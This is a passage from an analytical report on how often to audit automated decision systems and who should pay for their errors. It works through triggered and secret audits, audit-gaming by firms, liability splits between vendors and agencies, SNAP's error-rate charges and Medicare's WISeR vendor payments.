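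More auditing gives fresher evidence but takes up analysts' time that automation was supposed to save. Deng measured both effects on the same payments, with audit results arriving after three days.

| Transactions audited at random | Transactions people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the firm had too little evidence to release some transactions, so analysts had to read them. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate differs between datasets. With no delay in the results, the workload was lowest at 20% in the other two financial datasets that Deng tested this way.

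Slow results also make audits less useful. On a set of card payments with a 10% audit rate, the chance of having enough evidence to automate anything fell from 25% to 3% when results were delayed by seven hours. Delays can be much longer in benefit audits if reviewers have to write to an employer and wait for an answer.

The weak point is the assumed rate of change, which somebody has to choose. In a stress test, firms that assumed half the true rate wrongly approved unsafe automation up to 61% of the time, compared with at most 4% for firms that assumed the true rate. Firms that assumed 1.5 times the true rate almost never approved automation, even when it was safe. Deng tried to estimate the rate from past audits but found the records too sparse to be useful.

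The public datasets contain no real audits, so Deng simulated the audits and their delays. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a benefits agency should expect. The proof does not depend on the data and applies to any agency that cites last year's audit as evidence about this year's decisions.

### Audits after a change

An allowance for gradual change in the error rate doesn't cover a software update that raises it overnight, because the agency's earlier audits describe the old version. It makes sense for the agency to start again after each update with a triggered audit, which is prompted by an event instead of scheduled by date.

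In Keller's approach, as Kaio and Osaki explain it, the number of inspections per month should rise with the square root of the fault rate. If faults are four times as likely in the month after an update, the agency should audit twice as often that month.

Triggered audits can save a lot of money when changes cause most of the faults. Suppose the invented agency updates its software every three months and all its faults come from updates. It could audit once a quarter on dates unrelated to the updates, or one week after each update. Both plans need the same number of audits, but if audits never miss a fault, the second plan cuts the average detection delay from 1.5 months to about a week and the total monthly cost from $12,900 to $7,700.

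The agency could catch many of these faults without harming anyone. Before the release, it could run the old and new versions on last month's 10,000 claims and compare the results. The results would differ on about 200 claims, all granted by the old version and refused by the new one. A reviewer who read 20 of those would see the problem, whereas a random sample of 20 claims would probably contain none of them. The comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, so it doesn't replace the random audit.

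Some faults also begin without any event the agency would notice. An employer might change the layout of its pay stubs, or a vendor might alter a model without telling its customers. An agency that audits only after its own updates could miss such a fault for years. It needs regular audits as well, though they can be less frequent if triggered audits catch most faults.

Other events can also justify an audit, including an unexplained fall in the grant rate, several successful appeals about the same issue, and new eligibility rules, since software may apply the old rules to new claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends unscheduled reviews after incidents and unexpected changes, and says established methods can deliver limited assurance within six to eight weeks. The update would wrongly deny about 300 more people in that time, so an agency that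 already suspects a fault should check the relevant claims first.

Continuous auditing uses software to check the system all the time. This shortens the delay and spares staff repeated requests for documents. But the checking software also needs checking, which the same paper calls a potential "infinite regress".

### Known dates and secret dates

The formula assumes that faults begin by accident and that nobody hides them. But a deployer that knows when an audit will happen may behave better then than at other times.

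Air quality monitoring in the United States provided a large natural test of this. To save money, many sites measured particulate pollution only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare those days with the other five. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap.

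Local governments may have helped to coordinate the lower pollution on monitored days. They face penalties if a county exceeds the pollution limit, and on monitored days cities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less. Monitoring a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the EPA could have eliminated unmonitored days for roughly twice the price.

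*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports on its own performance 12 times. An auditor compares some of the reports with the true figure. When the firm overstated its performance by five percentage points every time, auditing every third report caught it at the first audit. When the firm knew the audit dates and overstated only in the reports the auditor would not check, no audit schedule in the simulation caught it.

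Choosing the audit dates at random made no difference if the firm learned them in advance. When the auditor kept them secret, in all 30 runs it caught a firm that always exaggerated, usually within the first few reports. The same was true of a firm that tried to guess the dates and reported honestly on the dates it guessed.

A firm can also avoid detection by reporting fewer cases, because the simulated auditor allows for chance and the allowance is wider for smaller samples. At a reported rate of 50%, the allowance is 3.1 points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100, so a five-point exaggeration passes if the firm cuts its sample to 100. If the invented agency reported an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 5%, the same test would catch it with 1,000 claims but not with 100.

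Requiring at least 500 cases per report exposed this tactic at the first audit, though it would also flag an honest firm with few cases. Burnat and Davidson also tried having the auditor check every later report after finding a gap of more than four points. This limited the damage from constant exaggeration but did nothing about a firm that knew the first audit dates, because the auditor never found a gap.

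The simulation shows which tactics can defeat which audits, but not how often firms use them, because Burnat and Davidson chose the tactics themselves and gave the simulated firm no profits or penalties to weigh. Zou's data are better evidence that people respond to a published schedule when they are close to a penalty.

Keeping audit dates secret can lengthen the wait for the next audit. If an audit is equally likely on any day, regardless of when the last one was, the average wait is twice as long as with evenly spaced audits. With four audits a year, it rises from 1.5 months to 3. An agency can avoid most of this increase by picking one random day in each quarter, which gives an average wait of 1.75 months. But once that quarter's audit has taken place, everyone knows there won't be another until the next quarter.

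Claims audits have an advantage over air monitors because past decisions stay on file, while past pollution disperses. Even if the deployer knows the audit date, the auditor can sample decisions from every day since the last audit, so the deployer gains nothing by being careful only on audit days. The auditor must have access to complete records and must draw the sample, since a deployer that picks the claims could leave out the ones it decided badly.

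### Intervals set by law

Laws on automated systems mostly require yearly checks or leave the interval open. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has one of the clearest timetables, though it does not cover benefit claims. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the serious risks their services pose to the public at least once a year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

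For the invented agency, auditing 100 claims once a year would be too infrequent. The total cost would be about twice the minimum, even if the audit never missed a fault. A yearly audit would be the best choice if each audit cost $300,000, or if a fault harmed only about 13 people a month. Auditing a whole platform costs far more than reviewing 100 claims, so a yearly cycle is easier to defend for platform audits.

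A yearly audit also has to be thorough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviews most of the first reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024. It criticises gaps in what the auditors covered and their apparent reluctance to interpret the law or seriously assess risks to society. If each yearly audit had only a 50% chance of finding an existing fault, detection would take 18 months on average instead of 6.

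New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The test compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a rejected applicant deserved the job. This makes the test closer to outcome monitoring than to a sample audit. The test remains valid for up to a year, even if the tool changes the next day.

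Benefit programmes can run audits on shorter cycles. The US Department of Labor samples unemployment decisions every quarter, which is close to the 3.1 months in the worked example, and states sample food assistance cases every month.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to monitor the outcomes of their systems "on a scheduled basis", but the government sets no fixed interval. Departments must also complete a questionnaire about each system's risks at the design stage and again before launch. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, they must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant modification to a newer system also requires a new check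 that it complies with the directive.

Canada's guidance suggests updating the questionnaire more often if a system handles many cases, affects many people, operates in a fast-changing environment or has a high impact. These factors fit the formula well because more cases and more serious consequences increase the harm a fault does each month, and a changing environment increases the fault rate. If the invented agency handled four times as many claims and a fault affected the same share of them, it should audit twice as often.

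A department could answer every question on time without discovering that its system was wrongly denying people, because updating a questionnaire doesn't involve deciding claims again. Canada's flexible approach also lets the department that runs the system choose the schedule. A department that bears little of the harm from its errors has a reason to choose a long interval.

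## Making agencies and vendors pay for errors

An agency or company that bears little of the harm from its errors will audit less often than it should. A law or contract can correct this by charging the agency or company for those errors. Economists have studied whom to charge and when a charge changes behaviour. In the US, SNAP will soon charge states according to a sampled error rate, while Medicare's WISeR trial pays vendors for denials.

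### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Claimants at the invented agency can't stop a faulty update, but the agency can catch the fault before release by comparing the old and new versions and having a reviewer read 20 claims. At $200 a claim, this check costs $4,000. If a fault wrongly denies about 130 people before the monthly audits catch it, at $500 of harm each, it does $65,000 of harm. If one update in eight has a fault, the expected harm from an unchecked update is about $8,100, so the check is worth its cost.

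A vendor that sells the same update to ten agencies might be able to run the check once for all of them, which would make it the better party to charge. But a vendor can't test for problems with a form it has never seen. If the agency and the vendor can bargain, it also matters less which of them pays first, because an agency that has to compensate claimants can demand that the vendor reimburse it. Claimants have no contract with the vendor and can't make such a bargain.

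Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the second test as an inequality in 1947. A party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Here $4,000 is less than one-eighth of $65,000, so an agency that skips the check is negligent.

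In theory, the agency runs the check under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a careful agency pays nothing for the errors that remain, so it has no reason to look for precautions that a court wouldn't think to ask about. The court also needs to know what the check costs and how likely a fault is, and the agency holds most of that information. Strict liability avoids both problems, but it can discourage useful automation. An agency that pays for every error and gets no credit for faster decisions may keep a slow manual process that serves claimants worse.

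Both rules fail if few victims seek compensation. If only 10% of those wrongly denied do so, the agency expects to pay about $810 for an unchecked update, so it saves money by skipping the $4,000 check. A court could restore the incentive to check by multiplying each award by ten, but public agencies are often immune even from ordinary damages.

### Dividing liability between vendor and operator

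The vendor determines the system's quality, and the operator decides how closely to monitor it. The economists De Chiara, Manna and Singh modelled the operator's liability and found that holding the operator liable helps only if this induces the operator to monitor. Obidzinski and Oytana modelled a harm that depends on both an algorithm's quality and the effort a person puts into judgment.

A simple calculation for the invented agency shows why the division matters. It rests on these assumptions:

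- The system gets 5% of claims wrong, and each error does $500 of harm, or $25 per claim decided.
- The vendor can cut the error rate to 3% by spending $4 a claim.
- The agency can have a reviewer check every claim quickly for $15, which catches 80% of the errors.
- The agency can't judge the system's quality in advance, so it won't pay extra for a better one.
- Each party minimises its own costs, and victims collect everything they are owed.

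| Who pays for the harm | Vendor improves the system | Agency checks claims | Harm plus prevention, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | $25 |
| Agency pays all | No | Yes | $20 |
| Agency 70%, vendor 30% | No | No | $25 |
| Half each | Yes | No | $19 |
| Vendor pays all | Yes | No | $19 |

The 70–30 split between agency and vendor is as bad as no liability. A check would cost the agency $15 but save it only $14 (70% of $20). An improvement would cost the vendor $4 but save it only $3 (30% of $10). The agency's share is too small to make checking worthwhile, yet it leaves the vendor with too little liability to justify the improvement.

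The best rule depends on the costs. If a quick check cost $5 instead of $15, charging the agency for everything would reduce the total to $10, because checking would then be the cheapest way to prevent harm.

Liability also gives agencies less reason to monitor a system as it improves. At an error rate of 3%, a $15 check prevents only $12 of harm on average, so even an agency that paid for all the harm would stop checking. That makes sense while the rate stays at 3%, but it leaves nobody checking if an update raises the rate to 5%.

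### Vendors that can't pay

These calculations assume that whoever owes the money can pay it. A small vendor can lose no more than its assets, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed as the problem of "judgment-proof" parties. Contracts can also cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees.

If the invented agency's vendor has its liability capped at $120,000, it pays a fifth of the $600,000 of harm caused by a six-month fault. If one update in eight has such a fault, each update carries $75,000 of expected harm but only $15,000 of expected liability for the vendor. The vendor would still pay $4,000 to compare the two versions, but it would refuse a $20,000 precaution that was well worth taking. The cap also gives the vendor less reason to find a fault quickly. At $100,000 of harm a month, the vendor reaches the cap in about five weeks and owes nothing more if the fault continues.

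Liability insurance gives victims someone who can pay, and an insurer can demand audits or charge careless vendors more. If it does neither, insurance weakens the incentive to take care. Insurers are also wary of losses that happen at the same time, because pooling the risk then doesn't help much. When one faulty update reaches 50 agencies, all 50 may claim in the same month.

An insurer can respond by excluding AI from its policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, so a vendor may still have cover under a professional liability policy. If it has none, compensation can come only from the vendor's own assets, and a small vendor again has the weak incentives of a judgment-proof party.

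A government rarely runs out of money by paying for errors, but the money comes from taxpayers rather than the officials who choose how to run the system. If the government cuts the programme to cover the cost, claimants pay instead.

### What SNAP will charge the states

State agencies decide who gets food assistance and how much, while the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Starting in October 2027, states will pay a share that depends on their payment error rate. Caseworkers make many of these decisions, often with help from software, and a state will owe the same amount whether a person or the software made the mistake.

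| Measured payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, slightly lower than the year before (USDA, 2026). Overpayments and underpayments together came to $10.1 billion.

A state's charge in the first year is based on its error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever it chooses, and after that on its rate from three years earlier. On the 2025 figures, 35 states would owe something, according to *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026). Nine states would pay nothing because their rates were low, and six states and Washington, D.C., would pay nothing at first because their rates were very high.

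States with an error rate of 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 or 2026 can delay paying their share of benefits for up to two years. A state at 13.3% must pay 15% of its benefits, while one at 13.4% pays nothing until the delay ends. On $1 billion of annual benefits, the state with the higher error rate saves $150 million a year during the delay. States just below the threshold therefore had a reason to let their error rates rise slightly until fiscal 2026 ended in September, although there is no evidence that any did so deliberately.

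To measure the rate, states together review a random sample of about 50,000 cases a year, out of roughly 22 million households. A review takes about nine hours, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the total cost at about $92 million. Federal staff then recheck around a third of the sampled cases. In fiscal 2023 they rechecked between 155 cases (Delaware) and 428 (Wisconsin) per state, and the number had little relation to the size of a state's caseload.

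### A charge that depends on luck

The samples are too small for brackets this narrow. On average, a state's rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, more than twice the width of the middle brackets.

Kentucky's measured rate in fiscal 2023 was 7.27%, with a standard error of 0.95 points. If that was also its true rate, Kentucky belonged in the 5% bracket, which extends from 1.34 standard errors below that rate to 0.77 above it. On a normal curve, a fresh sample would fall below the bracket 9% of the time and above it 22% of the time, so Kentucky would have a 31% chance of landing in the wrong bracket through sampling error alone. Bauer and Schanzenbach made the same calculation for other states.

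| State | Measured rate, fiscal 2023 | Chance of paying 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 7.27% | 9% | 69% | 22% | under 1% |
| Colorado | 8.61% | 1% | 29% | 57% | 12% |
| Illinois | 9.91% | under 1% | 3% | 51% | 46% |

The table treats each measured rate as the true one, so it shows the effect of sampling and doesn't predict any state's bill. A large state like California could have owed nothing or more than $2 billion.

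An older federal penalty, which still applies, allows for this uncertainty by making a state liable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate two years in a row. The new charge uses only the central estimate.

Bauer and Schanzenbach are partly right to conclude that so much randomness weakens a state's incentive to improve, but randomness also means that a state can save money, on average, from an improvement too small to move its true rate into a lower bracket. With perfect measurement, a state that cut its true rate from 7.27% to 6.27% would save nothing, because both rates are in the same bracket. With Kentucky's sampling error, the same improvement reduces the average charge from 5.7% of benefits to 3.2%, or by about $24 million a year for every $1 billion of benefits. But a state can't rely on that saving in any given year,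 and it usually arrives three years after the work. Nearly every state must balance its budget annually, so a state may not hire more staff now for an unpredictable reward.

A larger sample would help. The states and the federal government would need almost five times as many reviews to shrink the typical confidence interval to the width of a bracket. If costs rose in proportion, this would cost about $430 million a year, less than half a percent of benefits. Illinois would still have nearly even odds of landing on either side of 10%, a problem that any cut-off creates for states close to it. A smooth scale would not solve the problem by itself. If the charge rose steadily from 0% of benefits at an error rate of 6% to 15% at a rate of 10%, a standard error of 1.1 points would still move it by about 4% of benefits.

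### The case for charging states

The charges follow Calabresi's principle, since states run the programme and can prevent errors much more easily than the federal government can. Until now, a state that spent more on checking bore part of the expense while the federal government kept the savings. USDA describes the charges as "real financial consequences" for states that mismanage taxpayers' money. They work like strict liability, because USDA doesn't have to prove that a state was careless.

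Chance can't explain all the differences between states' error rates. Idaho, South Dakota, Vermont, Wisconsin and Wyoming stayed below 6% every year from fiscal 2022 to 2025. In fiscal 2023, eight states and Washington, D.C., had rates whose entire confidence intervals were at or above 13.33%. Sampling can distinguish very low error rates from very high ones, but it can't reliably distinguish 7% from 9%.

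The larger problem is that the rate leaves out eligible households that the state wrongly rejects. States audit denials separately, but those audits don't affect the charge. A caseworker who is unsure about an application can therefore protect the state by refusing it, whereas wrongly approving it may count against the state. A state that tunes a computer program to reduce its error rate would push the program toward refusing doubtful applications too.

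The charge is also high compared with the errors. A state with a 10% error rate pays 15% of its total benefits, or one and a half times the value of its errors, and some of those errors were underpayments that cost the federal government nothing. A charge larger than the harm it is meant to prevent can lead people to give up a useful activity. Bauer and Schanzenbach expect some states to restrict eligibility and others to leave SNAP altogether, and say the Congressional Budget Office reached a similar conclusion. They want Congress to repeal the charges. Nine organisations representing state and local governments and their officials have instead asked for a delay until fiscal 2030, to give states time to reduce their errors.

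### How WISeR pays for denials

Wrongful denials cost states nothing under SNAP's rules, and they can be profitable for vendors under WISeR's. Under WISeR, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has since January 2026 hired technology companies to review requests for 13 kinds of treatment in six states. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays it. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Medicare's ordinary claims contractors are paid what such reviews cost, whereas WISeR vendors are paid a share of the spending they avert.

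CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for each denied request:

1. CMS takes the average amount that Medicare paid for the treatment in that area over the previous 12 months.
2. It subtracts a discount equal to the share of claims that ordinary contractors were already denying for medical reasons in 2025.
3. It multiplies the result by 25%.
4. It multiplies again by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's quality score.

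With a 3% discount and a good quality score, the vendor earns $2,425 for denying a treatment that would cost Medicare $10,000, and nothing for approving it.

If the patient was entitled to the treatment, the vendor's position depends on what the doctor does next. The table assumes that each clinician review costs the vendor $100 and that software can approve requests at almost no cost.

| The vendor's decision | CMS pays the vendor | Cost of clinicians' reviews | Vendor's net gain |
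|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Denies it, and nobody contests | $2,425 | $100 | $2,325 |
| Denies it, and the doctor resubmits and wins | $0 | $200 | −$200 |

The vendor keeps as much from an uncontested wrongful denial as from a correct one. On these figures, wrongful denials are profitable on average unless doctors get more than 92% of them reversed. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of denials. WISeR lets doctors resubmit a request without a formal appeal, so they may contest a larger share, but a reversal rate above 92% seems unlikely.

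If CMS withholds or recovers the payment after a reversal, the vendor loses only what it had gained. It doesn't compensate the patient for months of pain or the doctor's office for the hours its staff spent on paperwork. Liability would normally cover at least some of that harm.

### Do the safeguards work?

CMS argues that these rules discourage wrongful denials. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists four safeguards besides the recovery of payments: a clinician must review each denial, doctors can resubmit as often as they like, vendors get a single payment per patient and treatment, and CMS audits the decisions.

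A clinician can stop a denial that has no medical basis, but the vendor supplies the clinicians and earns money when they agree with a recommendation to deny. Automation bias may also lead them to accept the system's recommendation. CMS could test this safeguard by giving clinicians requests it knows to be valid, each with a recommendation to deny, and counting how many they approve.

Unlimited resubmission gives the vendor a modest reason to decide correctly the first time, since it pays for every further review. At $100 a review, a doctor would have to resubmit more than 20 times to use up the vendor's $2,425. A doctor can ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise, so a resubmission need not just repeat the same form. But the doctor's staff have to do the work, and if the practice gives up, the vendor keeps its payment.

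The limit of one payment per patient also has an exception. Under the participant guide, a request that arrives at least 120 days after the first decision counts as new. If a vendor refuses a patient in January and again in June, it can earn two payments.

A formal appeal is harder to reach than a resubmission. The patient can't appeal the refusal of a request made before treatment, and can appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. The doctor must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare is unlikely to pay. A patient who can't risk a large bill will probably go without the treatment, so there will be no denied claim to appeal and the vendor will keep its fee.

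Audits are the only safeguard that could catch wrongful denials nobody contests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, inaccurate decisions lower a vendor's quality score, and a high rate of them can end its participation. But the score affects payments only slightly. A vendor that scores 85% or more gets full payment, one between 60% and 84% loses 5%, and one below 60% loses 10%. The score also covers more than accuracy, including timeliness.

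A vendor with 1,000 correct denials and full payment would earn slightly more by adding 112 uncontested wrongful denials, even if it fell to the lowest score, because 90% of 1,112 is just over 1,000. Further denials of this kind would add income, less the cost of the reviews. The quality adjustment is therefore too weak to deter a vendor that wants to deny more. Expulsion would be a much stronger deterrent because the vendor would lose years of payments, but it works only if vendors believe CMS would replace them mid-trial.

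Another rule exempts doctors from review for at least a year if they have made at least ten requests and a vendor has approved at least 90% of them. Vendors then recheck these doctors by asking for no more than ten records a year. This sensibly spares reliable doctors paperwork, but it gives vendors a further reason to deny requests, since they earn nothing from exempt doctors. For example, a vendor that denies two of a doctor's ten requests keeps that doctor subject to review.

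These rules show what a vendor could gain, but they aren't evidence of how any vendor has behaved. Companies may decide honestly because of professional standards, the threat of publicity or the hope of future contracts. The trial also addresses a real problem. CMS chose treatments with a history of fraud or overuse, some of which can injure patients who don't need them. A contractor paid only for its costs gains nothing by finding waste.

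### What the records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the trial and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. According to EFF, the records show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. Many decisions missed the three-day target, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors described patients who cried from pain while they waited.

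The records also include an error in favor of approval. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. CMS had refused to postpone the launch. The payment rules can't explain these approvals, because Innovaccer would earn nothing from them. But the approvals may have let through some of the wasteful treatment that the trial was meant to stop.

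In October, EFF published over 800 more pages, Cohen and Guariglia report. The pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes these letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Genzeon in New Jersey that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It told Zyter in Arizona that the company had sent no decision letters. It questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions", and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments because the company's online portal had missed two deadlines.

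Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said that it had joined about a month after the others, that the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review, and that it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. The release contains no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS had not yet commented when Hanson published the story in November. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal officials have defended the trial more generally, arguing that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

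The evidence of delay is strong because it comes from CMS's own letters and status reports as well as from doctors. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that treatments that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks to get approved. A slow start may explain much of this delay, and the vendors could improve.

The evidence that vendors wrongly denied treatment is weaker. A high denial rate does not show that the denials were wrong, and many may be correct because CMS picked treatments it suspected doctors were overusing. Some early requests may also have lacked documents that doctors were not used to sending. Only a sample audit could show how many denials were wrong. CMS says it audits accuracy, but neither EFF nor Hanson reports any results.

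Congress may end the trial before anyone finds out. A House committee approved a bill in June that would cut off the trial's funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the trial. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Charging for errors nobody contests

CMS could use a sample audit to take away a vendor's profit from wrongful denials that no patient challenged. If independent clinicians reviewed a random 5% of the vendor's denials and found that 8% of them were wrong, CMS could recover 8% of all the vendor's fees for the audited period. To make the vendor pay for the harm as well, CMS would have to add a charge for each estimated error.

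The invented agency could apply the same idea to both kinds of error. It could pay its vendor the same flat fee for every claim, whether granted or denied, and charge the vendor $500 for each wrong decision, using the monthly audit to estimate the number. The charge would average $150,000 a month at an error rate of 3%, and $250,000 after the update. The $100,000 increase equals the harm from the fault, so the vendor would have good reason to remove the fault if doing so cost less than that. The flat fee would have to cover the ordinary $150,000, or no vendor would sign the contract.

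This charge would depend partly on luck, as SNAP's does. With 100 reviews a month and a 5% error rate, each error in the sample adds $50,000 to the bill, and the monthly charge would typically differ from its average by about $110,000. If the agency settled the charge once a year instead, the typical difference would fall to about $31,000 per month of the contract. A large vendor could absorb that variation, but a small one might need a cap, which would weaken the vendor's incentive to find faults once the year's charges reached the limit.
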